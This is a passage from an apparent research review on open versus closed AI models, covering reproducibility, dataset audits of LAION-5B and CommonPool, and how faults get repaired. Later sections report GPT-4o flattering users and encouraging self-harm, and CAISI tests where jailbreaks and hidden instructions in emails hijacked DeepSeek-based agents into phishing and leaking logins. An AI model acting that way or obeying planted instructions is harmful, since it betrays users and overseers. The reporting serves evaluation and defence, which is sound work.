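In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much published research depends on models that developers have withdrawn or plan to withdraw. They used a language model to extract every model run in 74,029 papers on language processing published between 2018 and June 2026. They checked 425 of the extracted models by hand and found that about 95 percent were correct. They then looked up the official retirement dates of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

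Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from one of these companies, 71.6 percent used at least one version that its developer had deprecated (announced it would withdraw) by June 2026. In 34.3 percent of the papers, at least one version had already been shut down. Many papers test several models, so losing one version does not necessarily make a paper impossible to repeat. For 1,348 papers, or about 7 percent, every closed model they used from the three companies had been shut down.

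The lifetimes are short compared with the time it takes to publish research and follow it up. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for December 11, 2026, sixteen months later. Researchers make the problem worse by keeping poor records, with only 14 percent of mentions of closed models giving the exact version. Dong and colleagues applied the dates for the whole family where a paper said only "GPT-4". They regard their totals as lower bounds because they had no dates for more than a quarter of the mentions. But using family dates could push the figures up, since some versions of GPT-4o had no announced end date when others were about to close.

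How much a model's retirement matters depends on what researchers used it for. If they used GPT-4 to label 10,000 social media posts, they can publish the labels, and others can check them by hand. If they claimed to have found a general weakness in language models, others can test newer models for it. But once the model is retired, nobody can reword a question to see whether an odd result persists. Dong and colleagues cite a software engineering study that could not fully reproduce any of 85 papers based on OpenAI models, partly because some model versions were retired or unspecified.

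Researchers who keep their own copy of a model's weights avoid this problem, even when the developer publishes nothing else. This is the clearest advantage of open-weight models for research. Researchers still need to take some care, because different hardware or software can change the results slightly. Nineteen percent of mentions of open-weight models did not give the model's size.

Researchers may not return to an old model even when they can. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers from 2019 to 2025. It measured how long each model's use took to peak, and the model's lifespan, defined as how long use stayed above half of that peak. With each later year of release, the time to peak fell by 27 percent and the lifespan by 23 percent. At that rate, a model released in 2022 would have less than half the lifespan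 of one released in 2019. The year of release predicted both measures better than whether the model was open.

The figures for the newest models are uncertain. Those released in 2023 had only three yearly counts by the end of 2025, and Trišović fitted a type of curve that can pass through any three points. But the decline in lifespan also appears across the earlier years. Scientists evidently abandon open models as well as closed ones, so keeping the weights makes it possible to repeat an experiment but gives researchers little reason to do so.

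### How many researchers choose open models, and why

Scientists mostly use open models. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cited any of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that people can adapt to many tasks, and separated the papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78 percent of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customised open models in 40 percent of adoptions, compared with 18 percent for closed models.

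That figure covers every kind of AI model. Models that analyse images, many of them small and several years old, accounted for 62 percent of the use. Use of closed models grew faster, by 423 percent a year from 2020 to 2023 compared with 24 percent for open models, though it started from almost nothing.

For language models, the split between open and closed is more even. In the language-processing papers that Dong and colleagues studied from 2023 onwards, 53.6 percent used a newer, larger open-weight language model, and 47.8 percent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many used both. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of the papers that used a closed model, so a good deal of what this field believes about closed language models is about OpenAI's products.

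*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose research used a language model. It concentrated on the roughly 40 percent that relied on a single model family, because researchers who compare many models will naturally include some open ones, while the choice of a single family better reflects their preferences. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of these single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 44.2 percent used OpenAI's GPT family, down from 80.9 percent in 2023.

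Dunivin argues that this does not show scientists turning to open science. Chinese models made up about 61 percent of the open-weight choices in 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up half. The share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 percent in 2025 to 8.6 percent in 2026. If researchers were choosing models because they were open, the leading Western open models should have gained as well.

Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight family, after allowing for the date and the field of research. To put that in more familiar terms, if 25 percent of other researchers chose an open-weight family, about 43 percent of those at Chinese institutions would. The preference was entirely for Chinese models. These are the estimated shares for 2026 after similar adjustments:

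| First or last author | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Dunivin suggests that price, performance, language and the professional networks around a model are likelier explanations than a commitment to openness, but could not separate their effects. Availability may also matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. It can't be the full explanation, though, because over half of the language-processing papers that Dong and colleagues attribute to China used a closed American model, about the same proportion as in the United States.

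The adjusted figures are less certain than they look because the location data have a serious gap. Among the single-family papers, Dunivin could find the country of a first or last author for 82 percent of those that used a closed model but only 66 percent of those that used an open one, and for 40 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. China also does not account for all of the growth. In the papers with usable data, the open-weight share rose by 23 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and papers with no observed link to China contributed 9 of those points.

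The evidence supports Dunivin's main point about motives, but motives matter less for the benefits of publication. A researcher who picks Qwen because it is cheap has still used a model that others can keep, rerun and examine. However, neither the researcher nor the critics have Qwen's training data, so the growth of open-weight research does little to help anyone check where a model's behaviour came from.

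### Which researchers benefit

Universities contributed to 87 percent of the papers that Miller and colleagues studied, companies contributed to 50 percent, and 35 percent were written jointly. About 65 percent had an author at an American organisation and 38 percent had one in China. Britain and Canada came next, at 6 percent each. The sample leans towards the United States, because it consists of well-cited papers, mostly in English and mostly about American models. It also leans towards universities, since companies publish less of what they do.

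Dong and colleagues have a much larger sample, and they measured how unevenly institutions used each type of model. Their Gini index is 0 when every institution has an equal share of the use and close to 1 when one institution has all of it. For closed language models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to between 0.82 and 0.83 in 2026. In 2026, it was in the same range for open models with up to 10 billion weights, but still 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion.

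A high index does not by itself prove unequal access, because some universities publish far more papers than others whatever models they use. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and the many small models descended from it provide a baseline, because they are free and run on modest hardware. Their index has stayed near 0.81. Institutions now use small open models about as evenly as they use BERT, or closed models through paid APIs. By this measure, free weights have not spread the use of newer models more widely than paid access has. Use of the largest open models remains more concentrated. This may be partly because a model that appears in few papers can appear at only a few institutions, but the cost of the hardware is an obvious explanation.

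Differences between countries are easier to see. These are the shares of language-processing papers from 2023 to 2026 that used each type of model at least once:

| Country | Closed | Newer open-weight | BERT and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56% | 68% | 51% |
| United States | 56% | 57% | 56% |
| Germany | 34% | 43% | 63% |
| India | 32% | 39% | 68% |
| Brazil | 29% | 23% | 51% |
| Bangladesh | 24% | 31% | 80% |

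Dong and colleagues found that in 2025, countries whose share of papers using newer open-weight models was ten percentage points higher had about 32 percent more income per person. The link also appeared in the two previous years. A ten-point higher share for closed models was associated with 14 percent more income in 2025, but that result could easily be due to chance. For BERT and its relatives, a ten-point higher share was associated with 26 percent less income. These are correlations between countries, and wealth may affect model choice through research budgets, training or the subjects people study.

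The pattern is the opposite of what supporters of publication might have expected, which was for poorer countries to rely on free weights and richer ones to pay for APIs. But BERT and its relatives are also free to download, so publication probably helps researchers in Bangladesh a great deal, mainly through small models from several years ago. Many of these researchers lack the hardware for newer open-weight models, whereas an API needs only an internet connection and some money for each use.

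Researchers limited to small models may also be at a professional disadvantage. Trišović and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with about 1.2 times as many citations, after controlling for field and year. The difference may be due more to the laboratories that can afford large models than to the models themselves. Dong and colleagues worry that reviewers worsen the inequality by demanding experiments on the newest systems, and propose requiring reviewers to explain why a paper needs such experiments.

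### Would the research have happened anyway?

All five studies describe what researchers did after developers published their models. Measuring the effect of publication also requires an estimate of what those researchers would have done without it. Economists who studied laboratory mice and satellite images could make this estimate because access changed for some mice and images but not others. There seems to be no equally convincing study of an AI model's release.

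Research activity among people who work on language models increased after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than three months earlier, which would have drawn people into the field anyway. A before-and-after comparison can separate LLaMA's effect from ChatGPT's only if it also includes researchers who were just as excited about ChatGPT but had no use for LLaMA's weights.

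Many of the 258 papers in the CSET study could have used a different open model. If Meta had kept Llama 2 closed, some of the people who fine-tuned it would have fine-tuned Mistral or Falcon instead. Any single release therefore probably matters much less than having open models at all. Some work might not have needed a published model. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way for models to process long texts, and at least seven other papers in the CSET sample adopted the method. The university researchers could perhaps have trained a small model of their own, but only a few rich organisations could have trained a model to replace Llama 3 in a study.

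The argument that open publication led to this research therefore rests on what the research requires. It is strong for studies of a large model's internal computations, because they require deep access to a large model, and few developers offer such access to closed ones. Research that only prompts a model can use open or closed models, so publication may have added very little to it beyond lower prices and a stable version.

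### Do findings on small models apply to the systems people use?

The median open-weight model in the papers that Dong and colleagues examined has 8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but those are certainly much larger than the median model too. New models have also grown faster than the models scientists use. According to Trišović and colleagues, the average model that scientists adopted in 2015 was 5.4 times larger than the average model that developers were building, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in scientific use.

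The gap matters much more for measurements than for techniques. If researchers find a faster training method on a small model, developers can try it on a large one and keep it if it works. But if an 8-billion-weight model gives biased answers to a tenth of some set of questions, that is almost no guide to the rate in GPT-6.2 Astra, which differs in size and training data and has a company's filters around it. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's performance and internal workings can change abruptly even when developers only add more data of a similar kind.

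Researchers can sometimes check findings about weaknesses on both open and closed models. Miller and colleagues describe two cases. One team fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one, on a handful of harmful examples, and both became more willing to answer harmful requests. Another team taught models made-up facts in the form "A is B" and found that neither GPT-3 nor the first Llama could reliably work out that B is A. However, two cases are weak evidence of how often open and closed models share a weakness, and all four models are now old.

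Studying open models and testing deployed systems work best together. Researchers can look inside an open model and change it to find out how a fault arises, then test whether a deployed system has the same fault. If it does, the cause may still be different. Without the second test, researchers have evidence only about the open model, which few members of the public use.

Publishing very large models could narrow the gap, but only for people who can run them. Shared facilities may help more than further releases. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar project in Europe, which run widely used open-weight models on their own hardware and let researchers inspect the internal computations for free. This lets a student with a laptop study a model that would not fit on any machine at their university.

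## What have outsiders found in published training datasets, and what followed?

Much of what outsiders know about AI training data comes from LAION-5B, an index of images on the web. In 2023 researchers found that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. Its makers withdrew it and later published a cleaned version, but by then others had copied the images and trained popular models on them.

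### LAION-5B and its early auditors

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, wanted to stop a few powerful companies from controlling AI, as O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. LAION also presented the release as the first chance for outsiders to audit and improve a dataset of that size. It advised against using the data in commercial products, but the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's first Imagen trained on parts of LAION's data.

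LAION's software selected the images automatically from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, keeping those that an AI model scored as matching their captions closely enough. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculate that viewing them all at one image per second, as a full-time job, would take 781 years. They also found 34 million captions that the software had labelled as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Most of those they checked were in English or another language, so anyone who relied on the labels to train a Luxembourgish model would have trained it mostly on other languages.

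In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane showed that 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels for pictures of people. MIT permanently withdrew the dataset. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M and found pornography, images of rape, racist slurs and degrading stereotypes. Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen after an audit of the LAION data found similar material. After the 2021 audit, LAION published LAION-5B, which is about fourteen times larger than LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues then compared the captions in LAION-400M with the English captions in LAION-5B and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 percent higher in LAION-5B.

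*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION only published links.

### How researchers searched for images they could not look at

LAION's leaders had known for some time that illegal images might be in the data. Its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to such images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. Ordinary users could not check for themselves, because it is illegal for them to search for child abuse images.

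In 2023 somebody who had tried and failed to get action on suspicious links took them to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the abuse of online services. The group's chief technologist, David Thiel, explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team worked in four main steps:

1. It selected links that were more likely to lead to illegal images, partly by using scores LAION had published for how likely each image was to be explicit.
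2. It sent these links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA can recognise an image even after somebody has resized it or altered it slightly. The researchers did not have to download or see anything.
3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could discard false alarms.
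4. It used the confirmed matches to identify other entries that were worth checking, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.

The team also compared LAION's published fingerprints with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material. The team used software from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list.

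Thiel published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The team had examined more than 32 million entries (*Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, The Register, 2023) and found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 404 Media).

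The confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million entries, so a random sample of a million would probably have contained none. PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken 37 years. The team could narrow the search because LAION had published the complete index and its scores. If a developer had let auditors see only a random sample, they would probably have found none of the images.

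LAION-5B had been public for more than a year, but only a few organisations had both the digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images and the legal permission needed to confirm that the dataset linked to such images.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) called this a precaution and added, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required the abuse data to be deleted immediately.

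LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers usually warn whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the press. With an earlier warning, LAION could have taken the links offline sooner. But Stanford's informant had already tried to get somebody to act.

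Many people had copies of the old dataset. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the two versions to get a list of them. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries, mostly ones that its software had rated as very likely explicit and whose captions contained suspicious words. Only 2,236 of them, about one in 29,000, matched the lists of known abuse material. Owners of old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal.

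LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal. It has 5.5 billion entries, and users must now state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it. LAION also removed 399 links to images of children that Human Rights Watch had reported as private, though it could confirm only some of them.

LAION says the 2,236 matches refute estimates of many thousands of abuse images. Thiel had guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team found, partly because about 30 percent of the links it checked were already dead. LAION's figure comes from more than 16 million fingerprints and addresses, so it is good evidence about images child protection groups had already catalogued. But it relied largely on exact fingerprints, which miss any image that has been changed, and no list can reveal images that nobody has catalogued.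 The total is still disputed, and it gets harder to settle as more links go dead.

### What nobody could recall

Other people still had copies of the index after it was withdrawn. Some time after the re-release, Hugging Face employee yjernite wrote in a notice titled *Legal issue(s)* that a Hugging Face user was apparently still hosting the original version, and recommended updating or removing it.

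Models trained on the data were a bigger problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had become the most popular model for generating explicit images, and people had built thousands of modified versions of it. "We can't take that back", said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Thiel urged websites to stop distributing versions without safety measures. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

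New copies soon replaced it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4 percent of all downloads of those models, and another copy had 1.1 percent.

The harm done by publishing the data is separate from the harm done by publishing the model. If the developers had trained Stable Diffusion on a private dataset with the same contents and then released the weights, nobody could have recalled the model either, and outsiders could not have found out what was in the data. Removing the abuse images would not have made the model safe. According to the Stanford report, the images likely had some influence on the model, but a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two.

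Publishing the index itself caused harm. Anyone who used it to download the full set of images received copies of illegal ones, which spread pictures of real victims further. The index also let developers train image generators without having to collect and check data themselves.

### Personal data in CommonPool and RVL-CDIP

In April 2023, while LAION-5B was still online, researchers released DataComp CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion images built in much the same way. They warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and their download software blurs faces unless the user turns blurring off. By 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than 2 million times.

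Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 percent of CommonPool, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal information, then checked flagged images by hand because the software often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers. They found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

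The researchers estimated how many résumés CommonPool contains from a sample of one thousandth of it. A keyword search of the sample flagged 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still online. Of those, 805 were readable résumés or cover letters that did not look fake, and the researchers matched 168 of these to someone with a public online presence. The full dataset should therefore contain about 168,000 such documents. Allowing for chance in the sampling, they put the figure between 136,000 and 200,000. The real number is probably higher, since the search was mainly in English and some genuine applicants have no public profile. Some of the résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or children's dates of birth.

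They also estimate that the face-blurring software missed at least 100 million images of faces. In one group of 139 images with faces, it had missed 20. The published data includes the coordinates the software uses to blur the other faces, so a user could extract those faces instead.

All these images were already on the web when CommonPool's creators collected the links. But people who post a résumé to find work have not agreed to let strangers train AI on it, and they may be unable to withdraw it later. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a document that its apparent owner had posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different website, which would have stayed online even if the owner deleted the post.

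*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a similar problem in an older public dataset of scanned documents. The documents came from lawsuits against tobacco companies and include social security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and people who had written to the companies. The auditors published a version without the sensitive details and, like LAION, withheld their locations in the original dataset, which is still online.

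### Are unpublished datasets any cleaner?

Supporters of publication reply that closed developers also scrape the web, so their data may be as bad or worse, and outsiders can't check it. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. Amazon has since provided some direct evidence.

Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected child sex abuse images to NCMEC in 2025, nearly all of which it had found in AI training data from outside sources. Bloomberg broke the story, and The Star ran it in full as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Google and OpenAI said they had also found and reported possible abuse material. Anthropic said it searched its training data but had not reported any.

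Amazon's count is far higher than LAION's, but its data were not necessarily worse. Amazon set its scanner to flag doubtful matches and said that a high percentage of them were false alarms. It also did not say how much data it had scanned, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Amazon says it removed the material before training, though outsiders cannot verify this. LAION failed to ensure that the material in its dataset was removed before training.

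Child protection workers could also do more with the Stanford team's findings than with Amazon's. The Stanford team reported web addresses, so NCMEC and its Canadian counterpart could start getting the images removed. Amazon gave NCMEC almost no information about where the images it found came from, and NCMEC called the reports "inactionable". Pfefferkorn notes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 under a category labelled "Generative AI". For six months, journalists and politicians took these to be reports of AI-generated images, though none were.

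Thiel criticises LAION's release of its dataset but also wants closed developers to open their training data to audit. Thiel thinks nobody should have released a scrape of the whole web without far more care, and that it belonged in a research setting if anywhere. That criticism is persuasive, because LAION could have avoided much of the harm. Child safety organisations already had fingerprints of most of the known images, and Thiel believes they could have helped LAION filter out every known one while it was assembling the dataset.

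However, LAION used those lists to clean the data only after outsiders had exposed the problem. Thorn says far more companies asked for help cleaning datasets in 2025 than before. The Stanford audit may have contributed, though by then companies also had other reasons to worry about what was in their data.

### The disclosure penalty

Published training data gives critics and lawyers evidence of its problems, so developers who release it face trouble that those who hide equally bad data mostly avoid. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a large text dataset called the Pile and later took it offline under pressure from copyright holders because it included pirated books, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

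The penalty can push a developer towards cleaning the data or towards hiding them. Let *L* be the loss from a scandal or lawsuit, *p* the chance that outsiders find a serious fault in published data, and *q* the chance that they find it if the data stay private. Publishing then adds an expected cost of

(*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is $20 million, *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 5 percent. Publishing the data as they are has an expected cost of $10 million, compared with $1 million for hiding them. If spending $2 million on cleaning would reduce *p* to 10 percent, publishing the cleaned data has an expected cost of $4 million, including the cleaning. The developer will clean and publish only if publication is worth more than $3 million to it in other ways. But if a regulator's inspections raised *q* to 40 percent, hiding the original data would have an expected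 cost of $8 million, and cleaning and publishing would be cheaper even with no other benefit.

Non-profit groups whose purpose is openness are the most likely to pay to clean datasets. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years assembling a replacement for the Pile from public-domain and openly licensed text. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that models trained on it performed about as well as similar models trained on unlicensed text, although one popular unlicensed dataset gave better results. LAION has also continued to publish datasets, including a collection of 13 million hours of video that it announces in *News & releases*.

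Companies may find it more attractive to hide what is in their training data. EleutherAI argues that dozens of lawsuits have barely changed where developers get their data but have greatly reduced what they say about it, and reports that researchers at some companies said lawsuits had kept them from publishing. Amazon's experience suggests that even partial disclosure can bring bad publicity. American law requires companies to report abuse images they find but not to search for them, so a company that never scanned its training data would have avoided that publicity. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose less.

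### Have developers become more secretive, and why?

People increasingly use models whose training data are secret. Longpre and colleagues classified 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which together accounted for about half of all downloads on the site:

| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
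| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The remaining downloads fell into neither group. These figures measure what people download, so they could change even if no developer became more secretive. In 2022 most downloads were of small models for tasks like classifying text. Since then people have moved to newer generative models, many from Chinese companies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 questions about how they build and distribute their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. IBM scored 95, so commercial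 developers can evidently disclose much more than most do.

The timing only loosely fits the explanation that lawsuits made companies less open about their training data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) calls lawsuits one of several factors and cites Google's T5 and Meta's first LLaMA as examples of earlier openness. Meta's LLaMA paper named the same pirated books that were in the Pile, and book authors used this disclosure when they sued Meta in July 2023. The Llama 2 paper, which did not list its data sources, came out eleven days later, so Meta had probably decided to withhold them before the suit, though perhaps with earlier lawsuits against other companies in mind.

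Competition is another likely cause. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become more valuable. Developers also use more licensed and private data than before, and they may have no right to publish it.

Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing power were among the topics companies were most secretive about. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Fear of scandals and copyright claims alone would not explain secrecy about computing power, because disclosing it would help rivals far more than it would help anyone suing over copyright. Commercial secrecy therefore probably explains a good part of the decline in openness. The penalty for disclosing data probably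 contributes too, but nobody has measured by how much. Laws requiring developers to summarise their training data could reduce that penalty by making every developer disclose something, provided that the summaries are detailed enough to reveal faults.

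## What happens after someone finds a fault in an open model?

LAION could withdraw its dataset but not the copies other people had made. Developers of open-weight models are in the same position. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned all users to an earlier version. That August it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose downloads later passed 3 million a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two releases. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

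### The route from discovery to repair

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can find the fault | The developer, testers it selects, and anyone using the app or API | Anyone who can run the model, including people who study its internals |
| Who needs to know | The developer | The developer and everyone running a copy |
| Who can repair it | The developer | The developer, or anyone with the skill and hardware |
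| How the repair reaches users | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | Each user has to install it |
| Who can check the repair | Outsiders, by testing the new version through the API | Anyone who can run both versions side by side |

A developer's control over a closed model helps only if the developer uses it to fix faults. If OpenAI had wanted to keep the GPT-4o update, nobody else could have repaired the model. Users of a closed model also can't decline an update that makes it worse for their purposes.

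Someone who finds a fault in an open model can tell the developer, but nobody has a full list of the other companies that host the model, adapt it or build it into products. The finder of a fault in a closed model at least knows whom to tell, though they may need legal protection from that company. For software, a public register gives each known security flaw a number, so companies can check whether their programs are affected. There is no equally established register of faults in model weights.

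Even users who hear about a repair may be slow to adopt it. A company that fine-tuned the faulty version has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected one and test the result. A report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warns that replacing a model can take months of work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that if many products depend on a few open models, one unrepaired flaw can make them all fail in the same way. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote this guidance with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

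### Repairs without the developer

Users of an open model can try to fix a fault themselves without waiting for the developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. Within a month the American search company Perplexity published a modified version called R1 1776. Perplexity's staff listed about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers. DeepSeek's licence allowed this, so Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's agreement or help, whereas nobody could have modified GPT-4o in this way without OpenAI's.

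The repair reached only people who switched to R1 1776, and compressing the model could partly undo it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered freely, but some refusals in line with Communist Party positions came back in a compressed copy of the kind people use to save memory. Somebody who tested only the uncompressed version would have missed this.

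Users can also undo a developer's repairs. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, so a company that adapts a model for its own product has to test the safeguards again.

### Security faults in Chinese models

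The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. Its first report on them, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests of two kinds of attack. In the first, testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The second was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of its user's. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running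 on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

Neither attack requires the weights, because both work by feeding text to the model. CAISI could have found these faults in a closed DeepSeek model through an API.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether DeepSeek changed anything in response. The US government treated the report partly as a warning to buyers. The Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and said that American AI dominates. CAISI therefore has a political reason to find faults in Chinese models. The weights are public, so sceptics can run the same models themselves, but they cannot repeat the whole evaluation because CAISI keeps some of its tests private.

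Later results suggest that these weaknesses come from how a developer trains a model rather than from publishing the weights. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

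GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, so API users may get better or worse safeguards than CAISI measured. CAISI did not modify the model to see how easily its refusals could be removed, which is the one test that requires the weights. It acknowledges that its results therefore show only the minimum that a determined misuser could get from the model.

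### Exaggerated performance

Developers can also overstate what a model can do. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, its own benchmark results put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

To reach that figure, CAISI estimated each model's ability (*θ*) and each task's difficulty (*δ*) from the pattern of successes and failures. It assumed that a model solves a task with probability

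1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

It then converted the abilities to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 60 percent. V4 Pro may have seen some of the public questions in training, or DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its comparison more trustworthy on this point. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

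Open weights benefit anyone who wants to reuse a secret test. CAISI could have measured V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API, but running its own copy kept the private questions away from the company. For the American models in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had to send its questions to outside cloud services.

An exaggerated score is also much easier to fix than a weak safeguard. Nobody has to retrain the model or install a new version, since a buyer only has to see the more accurate figure. The US government is starting to build in this kind of checking through an agreement, listed by NIST, under which CAISI will support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy AI.

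### Political censorship

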